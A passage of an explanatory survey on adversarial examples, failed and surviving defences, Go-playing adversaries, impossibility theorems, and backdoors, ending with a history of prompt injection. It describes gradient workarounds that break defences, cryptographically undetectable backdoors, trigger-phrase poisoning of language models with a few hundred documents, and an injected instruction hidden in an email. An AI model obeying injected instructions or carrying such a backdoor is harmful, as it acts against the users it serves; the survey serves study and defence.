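| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Adversarial examples made for one network rarely fooled another when the perturbations were smallest, but often did when they were larger, even if the two networks shared no training images. Accidental flaws in a single network would not produce this pattern.

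Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because the models learn roughly the same linear function. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues argued that examples transfer because models share non-robust features. They tested this by training five network designs on mislabelled images made with another network. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the other network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran made perturbations that did not transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them, which also fits this explanation.

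Because adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another, keeping a model secret offers limited protection against attackers. For each malware detector they attacked, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on only 100 files labelled by the detector. Attacks designed on the substitute worked almost as well as those designed with full knowledge of the detector.

### Whether people are affected

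People can usually read adversarial images easily, but they struggle with some noisy images that networks can classify. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly legible, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, although these looked almost normal. Schmidt and colleagues use this difference between people and networks to argue against theories that attribute adversarial examples to limits on all classifiers. Such limits would also apply to human vision, so they cannot explain why the same image fools a network but not a person.

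Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". People decide which images count as the same, and nothing in ordinary training makes a network follow their judgment. A robust model would need that judgment built into its training.

The evidence that people are immune to adversarial examples is weaker than it seems. The researchers' remarks about legibility are impressions, not measurements of how often people make mistakes. The researchers also designed the perturbations for networks. An equally strong attack on a person would require the gradient of human vision, which nobody can calculate, so researchers can only approximate such an attack.

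## Attempts to fix adversarial examples since 2013

Researchers have proposed many remedies despite disagreeing about the cause. By late 2020 there were more than 2,000 papers on the subject, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist attack. When other researchers re-examined published defences, most failed. Two approaches, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, have held up, but each protects only against changes of a specified type and size.

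### Three rounds of refutation

By 2017, most attempts to make networks classify adversarial images correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect such images and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much weaker than their developers believed, even against an attack that was not designed to evade detection. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack against each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

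Three of the ten methods used a second network, or an extra class in the original one, to recognise adversarial images. On handwritten digits, two of them caught at least 98% of the images made by an attacker who did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then attacked one of these two by combining the classifier and the detector into a single function and following its gradient to alter images so that they fooled both. The attack always succeeded, and the changes were only about 10% larger than those needed without a detector. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same two methods could catch 70% of adversarial images only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

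Nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) presented defences that they claimed, without a mathematical proof, would resist an attacker who knows everything about the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a usable gradient but leave the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat models that the papers had chosen. The other two defences used adversarial training.

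The new attacks worked around the missing gradient. Some defences first clean the image with a step that has no useful gradient. Because the cleaned image is almost the same as the original, an attacker can run that step normally and then calculate the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. Other defences alter the image at random, which makes any single gradient misleading. The attacker therefore averages the gradients over many random alterations. Four of the seven defences had 0% accuracy under such attacks when tested on their own.

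These results led researchers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost no one did so in 2017, but about a third of new defences came with such tests in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these better-tested defences were robust, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and reported every result in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They circumvented all thirteen, and most proved no more robust than a baseline model. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

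### Why the original tests had looked good

A gradient-based attack searches for an adversarial example and can fail to find one that exists. Many developers took the failure of their own attack as evidence that no adversarial example existed. Athalye and colleagues listed signs that the search is at fault: a one-step attack outperforms a many-step attack, random guessing succeeds where the gradient fails, or an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change, when the attacker could replace the whole image.

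By 2020, developers were making subtler mistakes when they tested their defences. They often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others set the attack to maximise a quantity that did not correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search would not have found inputs that fooled it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences they studied, and their attacks were always simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so they concluded that people cannot automate this kind of testing.

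Some developers also repeated known mistakes. One defence at ICLR 2020 kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, to make the gradient useless to attackers. Athalye and colleagues had explained two years earlier why this does not work. In later RobustBench tests, the defence's accuracy under attack was 18.5%, and four other published defences scored below 2%.

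Refuting a defence is also easier than proving that it works, because a critic needs only one successful attack, whereas the developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The version that lasted, which Madry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018, looks for the parameters θ that solve

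min_θ E [ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The inner part of this expression describes the attacker, who looks for the change δ within the limit that raises the loss J most. The outer part describes the developer, who adjusts the parameters to minimize the average (E) of that worst loss over the training images x and their labels y. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training software approximates it. It starts from a random change within the limit, takes about ten small steps in the gradient sign direction, and cuts back any pixel change that exceeds the limit. It then updates the model on the altered image.

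This search makes each training step take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images a model classifies correctly. Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for models listed by RobustBench, including the three groups below. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack.

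| Data and limit on each pixel value | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

For many of the CIFAR models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same design, so he used that of a similar network. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, and the other two figures hardly change.

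The objective also limits training to changes that satisfy |δᵢ| ≤ ε, so it does not prepare the model for an attacker who turns a few pixels from black to white or rotates the picture. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against one measure of distance gives only limited protection under others. A developer can add more kinds of change to the training, but has to think of them in advance, and searching for each kind takes more computation. The attack used in training also has to be strong. Several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined combined a new idea with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because their training attack was too weak.

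### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing lets a developer prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, no change with a Euclidean length below

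R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can replace it with another. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

The proof is based on the worst possible classifier. Changing the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The shift lowers p the most when the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and p then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). As long as r is less than R, this value stays above one half and the answer stays the same.

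Take noise of σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and suppose that 90% of the noisy copies receive the same label. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, the certified radius is about 0.64. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the usual 8/255 makes a change of length

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

which is almost three times as long. The certificate would cover a change of just under 3/255 on every value. An attack on an image without a certificate may still fail, but the proof no longer rules it out.

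Extending the radius to 1.74 with the same noise would require p to exceed 99.97%. The system can only estimate p from samples, so the network would have to give the same label to every one of about 27,000 noisy copies to bring the risk of a false certificate down to one in a thousand. More noise also extends the radius, but it makes the picture harder for the network to recognise, and noise of 0.5 is already half the distance from black to white.

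### The best results so far

RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and adjusts the result if someone finds a stronger attack. Its CIFAR-10 results, for perturbations limited to 8/255, show the field's progress.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training as presented in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
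| Best model in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model in 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the early gain came from more training data, as Schmidt and colleagues' work on sample sizes would suggest. The leading model of 2020 was trained on extra images. The best model without them used the same network design but reached only 57.14%.

The leading model in 2026 is one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to that model, appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack then lowered the figure to 73.10% by using the gradient workaround that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison still gives 75.28%. All such scores are upper limits, because a better attack can lower them.

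Results on harder data are worse. On CIFAR-100, the best model is 75.22% accurate on unaltered images and 42.66% accurate under attack. The ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7% accuracy under attacks that can change each pixel value by only half the usual limit. The ten most robust of them average 77.9% on unaltered photographs, 13 points below the best standard model.

### Whether scale would be enough

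Larger models and more data have improved many AI systems in a predictable way. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether this also holds for adversarial training. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on as many as 100 million artificial images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula. For perfectly realistic images it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

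According to the formula, the previous best model was too large for the amount of data its developers had used. A network less than a third of that size, trained on more images with the same amount of compute, scored about one point higher. With more compute, the researchers reached 73.71%, which is still the highest score in the table.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The exact number deserves little trust, because it extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computing used for the best model and because the researchers fitted the formula to only one family of networks and one set of images. But even if the estimate is far too high, matching people by this method would still be impractical.

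They then checked whether the 90% ceiling came from a fault in the formula. Three of them labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified, and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Attacks on a robust network can therefore fool people too, even though the changes stay within the usual limit.

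Part of the missing accuracy therefore comes from a flaw in the test. Without the invalid images, the model scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. The gap is 17 points, the same as before, so the flaw explains why no one can reach 100% but not why networks do worse than people. The three human judges were a small sample and, as members of the research team, hardly neutral. The attacks were also aimed at the network rather than at them.

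No model has since overtaken this one on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) returned to the question of what the networks have learned. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. With an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. If the region of images that a network confidently labels "cat" fills nearly all of the space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these regions had fewer dimensions, but even in the most robust networks the regions were far larger than those of real photographs. This is a correlation, and the paper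 shows a causal link only in a simplified model. The results suggest that adversarial training has reduced the problem without bringing networks close to human perception.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go avoids several difficulties of image classification. The rules define which moves an attacker may make and who has won, whereas with images someone has to decide whether an altered picture still shows the same thing. Resisting attacks doesn't inherently conflict with playing well, and the best Go programs are far stronger than any person.

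In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, even though the adversary played badly enough to lose to amateurs. It won by drawing KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. The same strategy worked against several other leading programs, and human experts can use it too.

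Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was the work of KataGo's developer, who had already begun to include positions from the ring attack in the program's training. The updated versions defended well against the original adversary, so Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries. One of these beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recover because of the rule against repeating a position. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The developer added examples of the new attacks too, but another variant of the ring attack then won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions before each move.

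The researchers next tried nine rounds in which they trained an adversary against the program and then the program against the adversary. The program learned to beat each adversary it had trained against. But a new one, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. The new adversary won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions, so the training had made attacks harder. The final adversary from the nine rounds took more computing to train and still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. All these adversaries used rings that differed in size, position or contents. People find the variants about equally easy to counter, but the program did not learn a defence that covered them all.

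The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program played at the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play, in which a program only faces opponents that play as it does. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck in the nine rounds, and used 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them.

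### How much progress this is

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between the 2018 model and the best model of late 2020. It rose another 8 points by 2024 and has not risen in the two years since. Researchers have also become better at recognising defences that don't work, and randomized smoothing provides guarantees that no later attack can overturn.

None of these methods fixes the problem. Even the best model misclassifies 26% of attacked images, compared with about 6% without an attack. An attacker who can choose among four random images has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that the model gets wrong. The 8/255 limit also excludes many changes that a real attacker could make. Adversarial training reduces the problem, but it takes more computing and lowers accuracy on clean images, so developers have a reason not to use it where they do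 not expect attacks. The Go results make it harder to blame the slow progress on badly chosen images or the conflict with clean accuracy, because new attacks still beat every defence in Go, where neither problem exists.

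## What impossibility theorems prove about adversarial examples and backdoors

The long record of broken defences raises the possibility that nobody can prevent adversarial examples. Several researchers have tried to prove this or something close to it, and others have proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect.

An impossibility theorem states that no method of a certain kind can reach a certain goal under certain assumptions. For example, no compression program can shorten every file without losing information, because there are 2^k different files of k bits and only 2^k − 1 shorter ones. Compression programs can still work very well on the files people store, because those files are full of regularities and make up a tiny share of all possible files.

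An impossibility theorem about AI applies to a real system only if its assumptions about the data, the model and the attacker hold for that system. Its reach also depends on whether it covers all data or only shows that some bad case exists, and on which remedies it rules out. Proofs that language models must hallucinate need the same scrutiny.

### Distances in high dimensions

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a geometric argument. In its simplest case, all the data lie on the surface of a sphere with radius 1 in d dimensions, and a classifier divides that surface into one region per class. If one class covers at most half the surface, the other classes together cover at least half. Expanding their combined region by ε adds every point within a distance ε of it. By a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere grows least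 under this expansion among all regions that cover half the sphere. In high dimensions, even an expanded hemisphere covers almost the whole sphere. Almost every point of the first class therefore lies within ε of a point with a different label, whatever the shape of the boundary.

A random example of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with a probability of at least

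1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

V measures how concentrated the class is. It is the class's highest density divided by the density it would have if spread evenly over the whole sphere, so V is 2 for a class that fills one hemisphere evenly. On an ordinary globe, about 10% of the northern hemisphere lies within 0.1 radii of the equator. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, all but about 3 in 100 million points in a hemisphere lie that close to the equator.

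Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound there:

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is again the highest density relative to an even spread, and ε is a Euclidean distance. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives ε = 1.74. At that distance, the bound guarantees something only if U is below about 2 billion, which is small for 3,072 dimensions. If 31 of the pixel values in a class's images were each limited to half their range and the rest were completely random, U would be 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

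Photographs are far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions, which would make U enormous or even infinite. Shafahi and colleagues answer that one can spread the class out by adding a little random noise to every image, then apply the theorem to the noisy images. The strength of the guarantee still depends on the density. If the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the usual threat model, the bound for the cube is below zero even for evenly spread data.

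Shafahi and colleagues' results also suggest that vulnerability to attack depends on the data rather than the number of dimensions. They prove that adding dimensions to an image of a digit, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, does not change the best robustness any classifier could reach, as long as ε grows in proportion. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, were much easier to attack than classifiers for enlarged digits, which have 3,136, even after adversarial training. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

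### The evidence from human vision

The theorem covers every way of dividing the cube into classes, including human judgement. If natural images satisfied its assumptions at a small ε, most photographs would lie very close to an image that people would see as something else. But people can still recognise what adversarial images show, a fact that Schmidt and colleagues used against theories of this kind. This suggests that natural images do not meet the worst-case assumptions, and that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust.

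This is an argument from experience, not a proof, because researchers cannot attack human vision as directly as they attack a network. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues add in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. People may therefore be robust partly because they give up some accuracy.

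A related group of theorems counts an altered input as adversarial only if the model's answer is wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that these proofs start from an existing region of errors and show that, if the data are concentrated in the geometric sense, small changes can move many inputs into it. The proofs therefore don't apply to a classifier without errors. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates this concentration from data. Because concentration limits how robust any model can be, measuring it is a better guide to real images than assuming the worst case.

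### A trade-off in an artificial problem

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited training data. In their artificial problem, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average's sign is right in 99.87% of cases. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this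 feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

In this setting, no classifier can be highly accurate both with and without an attack. Suppose one is 99% accurate without an attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier gets these right only if it follows the weak features. Since it makes errors in at most 1% of all cases, it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of that 5%. An attacker can take an example whose strong feature is right and shift its weak features, so that it looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier then follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong label. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most one fifth of 95%, or 19%.

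| Accuracy without an attack | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The theorem does not rule out the classifier in the top row, and Tsipras and colleagues show that, for a type of linear classifier, adversarial training finds it but ordinary training does not. They also looked for the conflict between accuracy and robustness in real images. A model that classified handwritten digits using only the more predictive pixels was robust without adversarial training. As they let it use more of the other pixels, it became more accurate but less robust. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits when there were few training examples, but reduced it when there were many.

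Critics dispute how far the artificial problem applies to images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, an altered example is typically millions of times more likely to come from the other class than from its own, so the attacker has in effect changed the correct answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", because the classes in standard image sets are separated. Existing methods still lose clean accuracy in Bunzel's comparison, but the cause could be the methods rather than the images.

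### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A model with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit them all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes far more. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small L is hard to attack with small perturbations. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with N parameters, their law states that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

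L ≥ √(nd/N)

With N ≈ n parameters, L is at least about √d, which is large for images. Keeping L constant requires about nd parameters, d times as many.

The law assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits the training data more closely than it could without memorising part of that noise. It also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large, that small changes to them change the model only a little, and that the data have the geometric property that Shafahi and colleagues used, or are a mixture of groups that have it. Under this property, the output of any one smooth function hardly varies across the data, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly exp(N) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if N is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

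Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests that between 1 and 10 million parameters are needed, assuming the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions rather than all 784. For ImageNet it suggests at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that had been trained for robustness on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative" because they had to guess the effective dimension and the noise, and because the experiments measured a different kind of robustness.

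Bubeck and Sellke's theorem sets a minimum size for robust models but does not rule them out. They describe a smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits all the data in favourable cases, although they do not show that training would find it. They also point out that one can avoid the law by stopping training before the model fits the noise. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the law's assumption about the geometry of the data and then the one about how the model depends on its parameters. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to further kinds of data and to models with several outputs.

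### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is about a weakness that a dishonest trainer builds in, unlike the unintended weakness covered by the theorems about adversarial examples. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. The company wants a hidden way to get any application approved, so that it can sell this service to applicants.

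The method relies on digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company first trains an honest model and then adds a component that checks whether part of the application is a valid signature of the rest. For ordinary applications it never is, and the honest model decides. If the signature is valid, the added component overrides the honest model's decision. The company can give any application a valid signature by changing details that nobody would notice, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

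If the bank could find an application that the honest model and the altered one treat differently, that application would have to contain a valid signature, so the bank would have forged one without the secret key. Any efficient test that exposes the backdoor by trying inputs would therefore also break the signature scheme. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. With such a scheme, even someone who has seen several signed applications cannot create another.

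An expert who reads the model's parameters might still notice the added component, although this would not reveal how to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who can inspect everything. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm needs. Telling the tampered numbers from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. But this backdoor has the same trigger for every input, so anyone who sees it used once can copy it. The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer and a first layer that stays random. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to larger systems whose inner workings the trainer has deliberately scrambled.

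The result also means that, even if someone invented a perfectly robust training method, a dishonest trainer could deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example but which no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one. No efficient test of a finished model from an untrusted supplier can therefore establish that it is robust. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that further gradient steps leave it unchanged, so a little extra training is not a reliable remedy.

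The theorem still allows the buyer to check the training itself, if the buyer also controls the random numbers. This works if the supplier only provides computing power, but it is much harder if the buyer depends on the supplier's expertise. The buyer can also average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input, as in randomized smoothing. However, the noise has to be larger than the changes that trigger the backdoor, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan for it.

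### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as washing one's hands removes germs nobody can see. The technique goes back to a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs without knowing which inputs cause errors. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

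The same idea works for a model whose true answers follow a straight-line relationship. The defender draws a line through an input that an attacker may have chosen, picks two random points on it, and runs the model on those points instead. Each point on its own looks like ordinary data, for which the model is nearly always accurate. The defender extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input, then repeats the procedure and takes the median estimate. Randomized smoothing doesn't give this protection because it runs the model only on points near the suspicious input, and the attacker may have corrupted the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood.

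Because an attacker controls the model, this approach relies on assumptions about the world instead. It requires the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a few other simple types, such as a shallow decision tree. In the basic linear method, small errors grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues call their 2024 results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models, and they do not offer a version for photographs or text. But their proofs show that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed.

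### Backdoors planted through training data

Most attackers do not train the model they want to corrupt, but they may be able to place documents on the public web, where developers collect training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

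The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Using only 100 documents was not enough to achieve this. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1%, about 600 times as much. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

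If this holds for still larger models, an attacker would need about the same number of documents even as developers collect text from more and more places. However, gibberish is easy to produce and fairly harmless, and the researchers did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a finished product.

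*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels or responses attached to examples. The cryptographic theorem does not protect these attackers. If a model can learn the trigger rule from such examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the model to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched this prediction. A backdoor based on one secret position in the input became easier to plant and to reconstruct at the same rate, while one based on a cryptographically hard rule could be neither planted nor reconstructed.

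The defender in Kaneko's proof needs full access to the model and enough examples that trigger the backdoor. In practice, a defender may have no such examples and no reason to suspect a backdoor. The proof removes a theoretical obstacle to defence but does not show how to find the first trigger.

### "No method can" and "no known method does"

Showing that no method can fix a long-standing failure requires a proof, and later engineering cannot overturn that result unless one of the proof's assumptions fails. A record of failed attempts shows only that no known method works, and a single success would change that.

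For adversarial examples in natural images, only the weaker claim has good support. Dozens of defences have failed, but none of the theorems proves that a robust and accurate classifier of photographs cannot exist. Human vision suggests that one can, though there may be no affordable training method that produces it.

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can detect a narrow class of backdoors that a dishonest trainer can plant. A buyer can then only control the training, neutralise the backdoor without finding it, or avoid the supplier. No theorem rules out detecting backdoors planted through poisoned labels, but there is no reliable method for doing so.

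Many failures of language models are not yet defined precisely enough for proofs about them. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer and no meaningful limit on what an attacker may write, which leaves little hope of defences with provable guarantees. Without such definitions, it is just as hard to prove that no defence can exist.

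## Prompt injection since 2022

Prompt injection has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to images, because the attacker can write any text that fits into an email, a file or a web page. Even so, developers have made prompt injection much harder since 2022, and in their own tests the newest models resist nearly all attacks. Whether these results mean the problem is close to fixed depends largely on how the developers ran the tests.

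### How an injected instruction works

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The software places the text of the messages after the user's request, and the model generates its reply from the combined text. One message, from a hotel, confirms a booking and adds that any summary should end with a joke about penguins. If the summary ends with that joke, the hotel has carried out a prompt injection. Although the hotel has no authority over the assistant, its message contains a request, and the model has been trained to follow requests.

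The joke is harmless, but many assistants are now agents, which can use tools to send email, make payments or run code. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool returns a result, and the result joins the text on which the model bases every later action. One injected sentence can therefore affect everything the agent does afterwards. Anthropic considers these attacks especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for the user. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because a single public web page can hijack any vulnerable agent that opens it.

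Refusing to continue is not a good defence against prompt injection, because the agent has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the text around it. For example, an agent summarising a hotel's confirmation that contains an injection still has to include the booking details. Refusing is enough against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful.

### From a translation trick to self-copying documents

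In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, when told to translate a text, could follow an instruction inside the text instead. Simon Willison named this "prompt injection" within days, after SQL injection. At that stage, the user usually typed the text, and the victim was the developer whose instructions the model disregarded. This is now called direct prompt injection.

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, as chatbots were beginning to read web pages. They showed that an attacker no longer needed access to the conversation to make Microsoft's Bing Chat act against its user, and could instead place instructions where the model would later read them.

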